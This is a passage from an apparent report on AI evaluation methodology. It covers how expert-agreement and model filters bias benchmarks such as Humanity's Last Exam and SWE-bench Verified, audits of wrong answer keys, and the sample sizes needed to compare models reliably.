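Keeping only what experts agree on also removes contested material. In CELS, the part of FindTheFlaws made up of AI-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, reviewers judged each sentence separately. FindTheFlaws labels a sentence "ambiguous" when only one reviewer found a fault in it, and leaves such sentences out of its tests of AI models. They account for 890 of 4,843 sentences, or 18%. Presumably one reviewer missed a clear error in some of them, and competent people differ over others. An overseer would meet both kinds in real work.

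### A filter that raised agreement but not confidence

Improving a test's labels does not always make the test noticeably easier. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) describes a way to make test data for AI models that grade other AI systems. An AI customer-service agent handles the same task twice, once with instructions to behave well and once with instructions to behave less well. The two conversations might differ in friendliness, in clarity or in whether the agent solved the customer's problem. The label records which conversation should be better, but it can be wrong because agents do not always behave as instructed.

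Two language models then compare the conversations without seeing the label, and a pair is kept only if both prefer the one the label favours. To check the result, six people with backgrounds in software or computer science judged 150 unfiltered pairs in two panels of three. They chose the better conversation and rated their confidence as 0 (a guess), 1 (leaning) or 2 (certain).

The label matched the human majority on 73.3% of the 150 pairs and on 84.6% of the 104 that passed both filters. The human judges took no part in the filtering, so the 84.6% is free of the error that comes from using the same answers to filter pairs and to measure agreement. Their average confidence was 1.49 before filtering and 1.51 after. Chang and colleagues conclude that the filters did not make the comparisons trivial.

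The evidence for this is reasonable but limited. Confidence seems to reflect difficulty, since annotators agreed more often when all three were certain. Agreement among the annotators also hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.350 to 0.383. But the study could detect only differences in confidence of about 0.20 or more between the pairs kept and those removed, so it could have missed a modest shift towards easier pairs.

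The first filter produced nearly all of the gain in agreement. It removed 36 pairs, and the human majority disagreed with the label on 22 of them. The second filter removed another 10, but the majority agreed with the label on 8 of those, and agreement rose by only 0.4 points. The share of pairs lost also varied by subject. Among the 50 clarity pairs, agreement rose from 62% to 81%, but only 26 pairs remained.

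### Difficulty measured from successful attempts

A similar bias arises when difficulty is measured in hours. METR, a research non-profit, rates AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured as the time skilled people need for them. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the times for most of the longer tasks with human data come from 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length.

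METR still calculates most task lengths as the geometric mean of the successful completion times, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, which gives less weight to one very slow person. Tasks typically have only about four human attempts each, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable human time and relied on an expert's estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that in HCAST, one of the collections METR draws on, 61% of attempts succeeded and only 110 of 189 tasks had any successes.

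To see how this shortens the measured times, suppose that engineers' times on a task follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 hours, that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two, and that everyone stops after 8 hours. Half of the engineers succeed, and the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times is 4.6 hours. For a task with a median of 16 hours, only 16% succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 5.6 hours. The second task is twice as long as the first but would appear only about 20% longer. A one-hour task would be measured almost correctly, so the measurements mainly understate differences between long tasks. METR did pay people for up to 8 hours per task, but the spread of times here is assumed.

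METR acknowledges the bias and expects it to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeed. If the long tasks are harder than their recorded lengths suggest, METR is underestimating what AI models can do, and perhaps how fast they are improving.

METR left out failures because some people lacked the right expertise or gave up for unclear reasons, and the payment scheme rewarded them for abandoning a difficult task for one where they expected to earn more. Counting such an attempt as proof that the task is long would also be a mistake. A standard compromise is survival analysis, which treats a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. In a note on its method's limitations, METR (2026) says that this would lengthen the measured times.

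Other choices may make the task lengths too long. On a few issues from one of METR's own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR's tasks need less background knowledge than these issues did, but METR says on its method page that the recorded times probably still overstate how long a professional would take in everyday work. So it is unclear whether the lengths are too short or too long overall as a measure of such work. There is a stronger case that the bias differs between short and long tasks, because success rates fall as tasks get longer.

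METR also used an agreement filter for its shortest tasks, which take less than a minute. It wrote 71 and dropped five that more than one person had failed. With only three or four attempts per task, two failures could be bad luck or a sign of a faulty task.

### Fresh experts and split validators

The most direct remedy is to pay new experts to answer the questions that were kept. In the surgery part of CELS, the two reviewers agreed on 168 of the first 204 sentences, so their agreement on those 168 is 100% by definition. When three more experts judged the same sentences, their majority vote matched the label on 91.1%. A single additional expert matched 89.5% of the labels in law and 92.3% in a sample of the Lojban sentences. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 91.2% on the surgery sentences, which is well below experts if the baseline is 100% but level with them if it is 91.1%.

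For *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the science questions in GPQA-Diamond instead of relying on the original validators. These experts scored lower than OpenAI's model o1, which scored 77% to 78%. OpenAI later gave the GPQA expert baseline as 70% when it announced another science benchmark. Newly recruited experts provide a fairer baseline for comparison with a model than the people whose answers shaped the dataset, although the recruits may differ from the original validators in skill, effort or pay.

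Money spent on better filtering cannot be spent on fresh experts to measure human performance. In CELS, Recchia and colleagues could have based the labels on one expert's judgements and kept the second expert for measuring human performance. Instead, they required two experts to agree, because they prioritised label quality. This left no unused expert answers for most of the dataset, so the re-tests of surgery and Lojban cover only 20 arguments each.

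A cheaper option is to split the existing validators between filtering and scoring. If three people answer every question, the dataset's makers can filter on two people's answers and calculate the expert score from the third's. They can also rotate the roles, scoring each person only on questions selected by the other two, and average the three results. Rotation uses all three people's answers for scoring, but the average applies to questions selected by two validators. If the makers filter the final dataset on all three, its questions will be slightly different.

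On the medical questions, the lead clinician matched the key on 166, and the second reviewers matched it on 116 of those (70%). The second reviewers matched the key on 172 questions, and the lead clinician matched it on the same 116 of those (67%). Using the same answers to select the questions and measure accuracy would have given 100% in both cases. Selecting with one set of answers and scoring the other removes the effect of lucky guesses and slips, but not of anything the validators share. The lead clinician and the second reviewers had read the same GPT-4 answer, so 67% to 70% could still be too high for clinicians working alone.

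### Weighting and publishing the rejects

Dataset makers can represent all the questions written, including those filtered out, by weighting each surviving question by the inverse of its chance of surviving. Under the strict rule, a question that 20% of experts can answer survives 4% of the time, so it would count 25 times. These weights are unstable because a few questions dominate the result, and two or three answers are too few to estimate a question's difficulty. Weighting also cannot represent types of questions that never survive.

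It is safer to keep a random sample of the rejects. In the first example, the makers could keep a random one in five of the 16 questions that neither expert answered and count each five times. On average, this gives the true score of 60%. It requires no assumption about difficulty because the makers set the chance of keeping each question themselves. They need these questions only for the estimate and can still leave them out of the main test.

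Weighting by visible characteristics, such as subject or length, is easier but corrects less of the bias. Chang and colleagues reweighted their human sample to match the full dataset in four respects, including subject area and the AI model used, and their agreement figures changed by less than one point. This suggests that those four characteristics introduced little bias, but the check did not cover others. In Pan and Pan's arithmetic tasks, differences in the number of operations accounted for 42.8% of the 7.4-point gap, so adjusting for this obvious measure of difficulty would probably have left more than half of the gap.

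Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case where possible, and otherwise stating which cases the score covers. For an expert-validated dataset, this means publishing the rejected questions and every validator's answers, including the wrong ones. Other researchers can then apply a stricter or looser rule, score one validator on questions chosen by another, or ask a new expert about the disputed answer keys. The extra cost is small because the makers have already paid for the answers. Recchia and colleagues labelled the 97 medical questions instead of deleting them, so a clinician who has never seen GPT-4's arguments could still be asked about the 79 on which both doctors rejected the key in favour of the same answer.

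## What happens when only questions that defeat current models are kept

The medical questions on which both doctors rejected the answer key came from a set that Recchia and colleagues had chosen mostly because GPT-4's answers differed from the key. Filtering this way keeps questions that are too hard for the model, but also questions where the model is right and the key is wrong. Dataset makers accept this because a test on which every leading model scores 95% is of little use for comparing them.

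### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025, is the best-known test built this way. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions and competed for prizes. Before a question went to reviewers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted it, as did o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

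Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, from which about 13,000 questions passed. Each question then received one to three first-round reviews. Reviewers were told to look for precise questions with a single correct answer, but were not expected to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers approved 2,700 questions for the public set and held back others in a private set to check later whether models had overfitted to the public one.

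The public set had shrunk to 2,500 questions by April 2025. Phan and colleagues removed errors that outsiders had correctly reported under a bounty scheme and looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model got a question right with a search tool and wrong without one, someone checked it by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Questions from a backup pool replaced some of the losses. Removing searchable questions makes sense in a test of expertise, but it probably raised the share of wrong answer keys slightly, because it took out keys that the web confirms and so left a larger share that nobody can confirm.

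### Why the first scores were low but not zero

On the final public set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low accuracy is "partially by design". GPT-4o's score understates the share of the experts' difficult questions that it could answer, because the makers had already discarded those it answered correctly.

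The scores are above zero because a model does not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a model always gets 200 of 1,000 questions right, always gets 700 wrong, and gets each of the other 100 right half the time. A filter based on one attempt keeps the 700 and about 50 of the other 100. On a second attempt the model gets about 25 of those 50 right and scores 3.3%, although its ability has not changed. The same effect lets new clinicians score above 0% on questions that two earlier clinicians missed.

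Guessing on multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of HLE, is another source of right answers. If six models guess at random among five options, there is a 66% chance that at most one of them is right and the question passes. During filtering, each model is right on only 10% of the questions that pass, but if it guesses again, it is right on 20% of them. HLE's multiple-choice questions have five or more options, so a model that guessed on all of them and failed everything else would score at most about 5%. Three of the four filter models scored less than that. This may be because some questions have more than five options, and because the models chose tempting wrong answers more often than a random guesser would.

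The makers could have run the models again and removed any question a model got right the second time. They chose not to, and they warn that small changes in a score near zero are weak evidence of progress. Scale AI's Summer Yue likewise said in the company's *Humanity's Last Exam Results* that the correct answers in the final round of testing could be due to chance.

The filter can also make models look more overconfident on HLE than they are. Each model states its confidence in each answer, and at launch the gap between confidence and accuracy, known as calibration error, was above 80% for the models tested. Phan and colleagues call this strong evidence of confabulation. But suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, of which 80 are right. The filter removes those 80 questions and keeps the 20 the model got wrong, so on the remaining questions the model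 is 80% confident and never right. Models that took no part in the filtering were also badly overconfident, which suggests the problem is real. But they probably miss many of the same questions as the filter models, so their calibration errors are likely to be inflated too.

### How a filter changes the ranking of models

A model used to filter questions is at a disadvantage against models that were not used to filter them. Suppose two models each answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 200 of those questions are the same. Both score 30% on the full set. If the first model is the filter, 700 questions remain. The first model scores 0% on them, while the second answers 100 correctly and scores about 14%.

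Something like this seems to have happened on HLE. Llama 3.2 90B, which was not a filter model, scored 5.5% (± 0.9 points) on Scale AI's leaderboard for questions without images, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). GPT-4o, which was a filter model, scored 2.3% on the text-only questions in Phan and colleagues' table. GPT-4o was generally the stronger model, and the gap is too large to be sampling error, though the leaderboard used a slightly earlier version of the questions. HLE's launch results are therefore a poor guide to how the filter models compared with others of the same generation.

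Researchers knew about this problem before HLE. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered existing language tests with each of 18 models, using a procedure called AFLite. It trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of each question and removes the questions that the classifiers usually answer correctly. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models depended on which model had done the filtering, and a model usually ranked lower on a test it had filtered itself. Filtering also favored questions on which human annotators had disagreed, more so with stronger filter models, so comparisons between models rested on the most disputed labels. Tests that people had written to fool one model also lowered that model's scores the most.

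HLE filtered its questions with several models instead of one, which spreads the disadvantage among them but does not remove it. The effect on newer models' rankings should fade as they overtake all of the filter models. Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, which uses the 2,158 questions without images. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% with tools. Most of HLE was therefore hard for the models of late 2024 but did not stay hard for AI.

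HLE may be poor at separating the best models from the second best, even among newer models. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) analysed 29 models' answers to the multiple-choice questions without images. They used item response theory, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. A single general ability accounted for most of the pattern, and the subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in its main components. They conclude that the subset might have limited ability to distinguish the strongest models. Their analysis does not identify the cause, but wrong answer keys would contribute, because a question on which every strong model is marked wrong cannot show which of them is better.

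A filter can instead remove only questions that models solve reliably. CritPt v2 is a test of 70 physics problems, and its hard subset leaves out the 30 that seven frontier models all solved in each of five attempts, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. If each model had a 90% chance of solving a problem on any attempt, all 35 attempts would succeed only 2.5% of the time, so these models must almost never miss nearly all of the removed problems. Chance does little to lower the filter models' scores under this rule, because a single lucky success does not remove a problem. Removing the easy problems still lowers their scores. A model that solved all 30 of them and 30% of the other 40 would score 60% on the full test and 30% on the hard subset.

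### How a filter collects wrong keys

A model that answers a question correctly will not match a wrong key, so nearly all questions with wrong keys pass a model filter, while most sound questions do not. The share of wrong keys among the survivors is

wrong keys among survivors = *w*/(*w* + (1 − *w*)*s*)

where *w* is the share of submitted questions with a wrong key and *s* is the share of correctly keyed questions that defeat the models. The formula assumes that every question with a wrong key passes.

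On HLE, 13,000 of 70,000 submissions (18.6%) passed the filter and reached the reviewers. If 3% of submissions had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3/18.6, or 16%, of what the reviewers saw. The filter would have multiplied the contributors' quite low error rate by about five. This share rises as the filter models improve, because fewer sound questions defeat them. The table keeps the share of wrong keys among submissions at 3%.

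| Correctly keyed questions that defeat the models | Wrong keys among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 16% | 16% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 76% |

A dataset built with HLE's procedure and the models of late 2026 would fall near the bottom of this table unless contributors made far fewer mistakes or reviewers caught far more of them.

The 16% is only an illustration, because HLE's 70,000 attempts are not 70,000 distinct questions. A contributor who rewrites a question four times before the models fail has made five attempts. If the attempts came from 26,000 distinct questions, half would have passed the filter, and the same 3% of wrong answer keys would make up only 6% of the questions kept.

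But rewriting also creates mistakes. Suppose the models can answer every correct version of a question, and each new version has a 3% chance of containing an error that makes the answer key wrong. After ten versions, there is a 26% chance that at least one had such an error and passed the filter. The contributor would have no reason to suspect an error, since they were trying to write a question that defeats every model.

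The filter will remove some questions with wrong keys, for example because the models share the contributor's misconception and so match the key. If only 80% of the wrong keys passed, they would make up 13% of HLE's survivors instead of 16%. Reviewers then remove some of the rest. If 5% of keys were wrong initially, and reviewers caught half of the wrong keys and rejected sound questions no more often than they would otherwise, 15.5% of the keys in the dataset would be wrong. Very different assumptions about contributors and reviewers can therefore give about the same final figure, and an audit of the final questions cannot show which assumptions are right.

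Errors in the answer key affect more than AI models' scores. In a debate experiment, a judge who correctly rejects the argument for an answer that the key wrongly lists as correct is marked wrong.

### What the audits found

Phan and colleagues had students from leading US universities fully solve samples of HLE questions, in two rounds of about 200 each. When a student reported an error, the organisers, the question's author and the students discussed it until they reached a consensus. After the first round, the organisers removed or revised other questions with similar faults. In the second round, the estimated expert disagreement rate was 15.4%. With about 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is roughly 10% to 20%.

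FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported a higher figure in July 2025, after noticing odd questions while testing its agents on HLE. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes its report as finding that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions, plus or minus 3.7 points, had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed literature. The audit combined human review with AI-backed analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

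The makers responded with another review, covering biology, chemistry and health. Several experts looked at each question, and the disagreement rate was about 18%. If a single dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, just below the lower end of FutureHouse's interval. Much of the difference between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting a question as faulty, although the two audits did not cover exactly the same questions.

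The rule can matter much more than this. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong, and each of three reviewers independently rejects a wrong key 80% of the time and a correct key 8% of the time. If one objection is enough, the audit flags 30% of the questions. A majority rule flags 11%, and a unanimous rule flags 5%. Most of the questions in the 30% have correct keys, because correct keys outnumber wrong ones nine to one and reviewers sometimes reject a correct key. The unanimous rule misses nearly half of the wrong keys.

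FutureHouse blamed the incentives, arguing that trick questions that confused even their writers were encouraged because contributors had to show that models failed, but reviewers did not have to show that the answers were right. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the answer key said oganesson. FutureHouse points out that only five atoms of oganesson have ever been made, that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that papers on the abundance of noble gases do not count it as terrestrial matter. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the relevant US standard as allowing one hour for vials and requiring immediate use for ampules.

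Phan and colleagues reply that disagreement among reviewers does not prove that an answer is wrong. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the answer key using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. Some questions draw on contributors' laboratory experience, which a literature search will not find. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the options offered, and outside reviewers wrongly treated these as open-ended. Phan and colleagues add that experts disagree at similar rates on other demanding tests, and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

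These are good reasons not to read 29% as the share of wrong answer keys. But the point about laboratory experience is a weaker defence of the dataset, because if only the contributor can confirm an answer, nobody else can tell whether a model that disagrees is mistaken. The ampule question is also hard to defend on any of these grounds, because its answer depends on the contents of a published standard.

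A smaller check in physics gives a figure close to the makers' own. In preparing *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how well AI monitors detect faulty reasoning, researchers closely reviewed 99 HLE physics questions and judged 16 of the keys incorrect or physically impossible. The sample included only text-only questions with exact answers that required several steps of reasoning, so it does not represent all of HLE's physics questions. Still, the researchers had no particular reason to look for a high or a low number, and they counted only keys they judged wrong, which is a stricter criterion than disagreement.

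### Repairing the questions with help from models

In February 2026, a group at Alibaba released the most extensive re-check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covered all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the supporting explanation separately, and several frontier models made eight attempts each. Internal reviewers considered the experts' judgments and the models' attempts, and accepted 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections to questions that looked fixable, and models proposed further corrections. Internal experts chose or combined these proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are "uncertain", for example because experts could not agree or the team lacked the necessary specialist knowledge.

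The 1,143 revised and 689 uncertain questions make up about three-quarters of HLE, but not all of them are wrong. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which has no effect on a model's score. The published scores imply that about 26% of the text-only questions used for testing had a change to the question or the answer, and some of those changes corrected only notation. The uncertain questions may have correct keys that the team could not confirm, and they are unevenly spread across fields. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage, reviewers were uncertain about most of those in engineering and the humanities, so a score on only the certified questions would give these fields less weight than HLE does.

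Models score higher on the revised set. Zhai and colleagues report an average gain of 7 to 10 points, and in their main results, gains range from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all of the gain comes from questions with a new wording or a new answer key. The last column of the table below was calculated for this report from the published scores, assuming that revised questions were 26% of the total.

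| Model | Revised questions, original version | Revised questions, new version | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 24% |

After revision, every model scores higher on these questions than on the others, and the difference is largest for the weakest model. Grok trails Gemini by 24 points on the other questions but by only 6 on the revised ones.

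One explanation is that the models' answers influenced the new keys. The software's repair prompt gave a model the question, the original answer and earlier model responses, and asked it for the correct answer. Experts made the final decision, and Zhai and colleagues describe the model output as auxiliary evidence. But an unsure expert who sees several models agree may well side with them, as the clinicians often did with GPT-4. Where this happened and the models were wrong, the new key would count their shared mistake as correct.

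The original model filter could be a more innocent explanation. A question with a correct key had to be hard to get into HLE, but an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. Correcting the key lets models score on that easy question, so the revised questions should be easier than the rest even if no expert ever looked at a model's answer.

The scores are not enough to tell which explanation matters more. If wrong answer keys had been spread evenly across all submissions, even 2024 models could solve most of the corrected questions, and 2026 models should score well above 50% on them. Scores should also be well above 50% if experts had simply adopted the models' consensus. The revised set probably includes truly hard questions and perhaps some keys that are still wrong.

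One of the published corrections shows how difficult the judgement can be. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because two ways of doing the calculation on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers. The revised key is exactly 1, as the theory implies. An engineer who has measured the rate could reasonably defend the original key, while a model following the textbook account would give the new one.

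Using model answers to decide which questions get extra review can bias a dataset towards questions that models can solve, even if nobody changes an answer key. In the first stage, the team could send a question for another expert review if several strong models failed it, and they left out questions when in doubt. Suppose 1,000 questions all have correct keys and a model can solve 400 of them. If reviewers accept 90% of the questions the model solves and 60% of those it fails, they keep 360 of each. The set is then easier for the model, and its score rises from 40% to 50%.

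The results on confidence are better evidence that the repairs helped. On questions whose wording Zhai and colleagues had corrected, the models' average stated confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points. A model states its confidence without seeing the answer key, so a biased key could not have caused the rise. The rise suggests that the new wording is clearer, but it does not show that the new answers are right. The fall in calibration error, from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 on the revised questions, is less informative because it depends on the key. A direct test would be to have new experts solve a random sample of the revised questions without seeing either key or any model's answer.

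### Faults among the tasks that models fail

SWE-bench Verified shows that wrong answer keys can be concentrated among a test's hardest items even when its makers did not use a model filter. It contains 500 real software problems. An AI system must write a fix for each one, and automated tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the set in 2024 after hired developers had screened the problems, with three reviewing each one.

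In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. It chose these because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so working fixes failed.

The 59.4% fault rate was measured on the problems that were hard for o3, so it is weak evidence about the other 362. If those contained no faults, the rate for the whole set would be 16.4%. Faults are presumably less common among the 362, since a model that solves a problem consistently has passed its tests many times. An audit of a random sample would have found a much lower rate than 59.4%, but would have needed far more reviews to find the same 82 faulty problems.

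This makes model failures useful for deciding which keys to check first, but checking only those keys is risky because the repairs can raise scores but almost never lower them. If a test rejects correct fixes, reviewing failures will reveal the error, and repairing it will raise scores. A test that accepts a broken fix goes unreviewed because the model passes. The same happens to a wrong answer key when models make the same mistake as its author.

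### Revised versions and the remaining errors

As models improve, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of the points they lose. Suppose 15% of HLE's keys are wrong and a model never matches one of them, so its highest possible score is 85%. A model that scores 74%, about what Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2, has then answered 87% of the questions with correct keys correctly, and more than half of its apparent mistakes are errors in the key. In practice 85% is not a strict limit, because models matched the original keys on 8% to 20% of the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised.

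The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions divided equally between reasoning and knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the original questions were cleaned and refined with input from research communities. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond. The company's earlier HLE scores used only questions without images, whereas HLE-Diamond includes 272 with images, so a difference between a model's scores on the two sets could come from the images, the corrections or the choice of questions. How much the cleaning relied on model answers also matters, for the same reasons as in HLE-Verified.

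The Center for AI Safety also maintains HLE-Rolling, a version that it corrects as outside experts and other users report problems. According to Phan and colleagues, the makers replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set in September 2026. If "easy" means easy for current models, this adds a second model filter. The removed questions would then mostly be ones whose answer keys several strong models have matched, while the replacements come from a pool that went through the original filter. Each exchange could therefore raise the share of wrong answer keys unless someone solves the new questions in full.

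## How many questions a comparison needs

Even with a perfect answer key, a small test cannot tell apart two methods whose accuracies differ by only a few points. The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference, how often one method succeeds where the other fails, and whether the questions are related. The calculation is simplest when AI systems do all the answering and judging, as when researchers compare two models, or an AI judge's accuracy with and without a debate. Human judges differ from one another, which adds error that more questions cannot remove.

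### Standard errors and the smallest detectable difference

As explained earlier, an accuracy of *p* on *n* questions has a standard error (SE) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If methods A and B answer different sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is

SE of difference, separate questions = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This is larger than either standard error alone, partly because one method may happen to get an easier set. Giving both methods the same questions removes that source of luck. The formula for this paired comparison is

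SE of difference, same questions = √((*d* − *δ*²)/*n*)

where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one method gets right and *δ* is the difference in accuracy. When the difference is small, *δ*² hardly matters.

Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which method is better. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers, therefore uses only the questions that exactly one method gets right, and checks whether they split more unevenly between the methods than chance would explain. Suppose two methods answer 198 questions, and on 40 of them exactly one method is right. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, one method must be right on at least 27 of those 40, which is a lead of 14 questions, or 7 percentage points.

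Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly that large, the observed one will fall short of the threshold about half of the time. The true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger for 80% of experiments to succeed, so

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE ≈ 2.8 × SE

The table applies these formulas to methods that are right about 60% of the time. The last column assumes that on 20% of the questions, exactly one method is right. All figures except the number of questions are in percentage points.

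| Questions | 95% margin on one score | Minimum detectable effect, separate questions | Minimum detectable effect, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 | 19.4 | 12.5 |
| 198 | ±6.8 | 13.8 | 8.9 |
| 500 | ±4.3 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500. A paired comparison on 198 questions would usually miss a true gain of five points. Detecting a five-point gain with 80% power takes about 630 shared questions, and detecting a two-point gain takes about 3,900, because the number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

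The assumed 20% is close to the value measured in real models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually about *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.24 at 60% accuracy. That is half the variance of an unpaired comparison, so pairing roughly halves the number of questions needed. Pairing helps because models of similar overall ability tend to get the same questions wrong. The rule fails when models are mostly guessing, because their correct answers are then only weakly related.

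### Weak tests and exaggerated results

Researchers in language processing had evidence of this problem well before current models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined GLUE, a collection of language tests that was popular at the time. On one of these tests, MRPC, which has 1,725 items, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 points for a comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. (These figures are smaller than those in the table because the best models were right more than 90% of the time and mostly agreed with each other.) Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the published improvements they collected came from comparisons with adequate power. Most of the papers had not reported a significance test on the test set.

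Low power also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. Suppose debate truly adds 3 points to an AI judge's accuracy, and many teams each test it on 198 questions under the table's assumptions. Only about 15% of them would find a significant gain, because the observed gain has to exceed 6.2 points. Those teams would report an average gain of nearly 8 points, more than two and a half times the true effect. If only their results were published, the studies would appear to agree that debate helps much more than it does.

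### Asking the same question several times

Since a model's answers vary between attempts, some of the error in its score comes from its answers and some from the choice of questions. Miller gives a formula that separates the two:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((*ω*² + *σ*_A²/*K* + *σ*_B²/*K*)/*n*)

*K* is the number of answers each method gives per question. *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are the variances of each method's answers to a single question, and *ω*² is the variance across questions of the true gap between the methods. Increasing *K* shrinks only the *σ* terms.

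Miller's example has 198 questions, with both *σ*² terms equal to 1/6 and *ω*² equal to 1/9. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With one answer each, the same improvement would take about 600 questions. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, which would make the figures 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

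Even with unlimited answers to each question, the minimum detectable effect in this example would only fall to 6.6 points. The researcher would know exactly how each method performs on these 198 questions, but a different 198 might favour the other method. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 969 questions even if the models' answers never varied, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

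Repeated sampling is still worth doing, because Wang found that the noise from sampling answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two models that each solve about half of the 164 questions in HumanEval, a programming test, the gap needed for significance falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 when researchers also average many answers to each question. The benefit is greatest for closely related models. In one comparison of two versions trained from the same starting point, the question noise was about a sixth of the answer noise.

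Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, moves the randomness from the answers to the choice of questions, where averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of getting a true-or-false question right will always get it right, and one with a 40% chance will always get it wrong. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that a lower temperature reduced the answer noise but raised the question noise, so the total stayed about the same.

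With enough answers, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of being right on every true-or-false question. Sampling many answers to each question will show that the second is better, although both would score 100% if each submitted the majority vote of its answers.

### Margins of error that leave something out

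Some published margins of error include only the variation between reruns on the same questions. One example is the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on 89 command-line tasks. Its intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the intervals to include variation from the choice of tasks and of the software through which the models act, and found that they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

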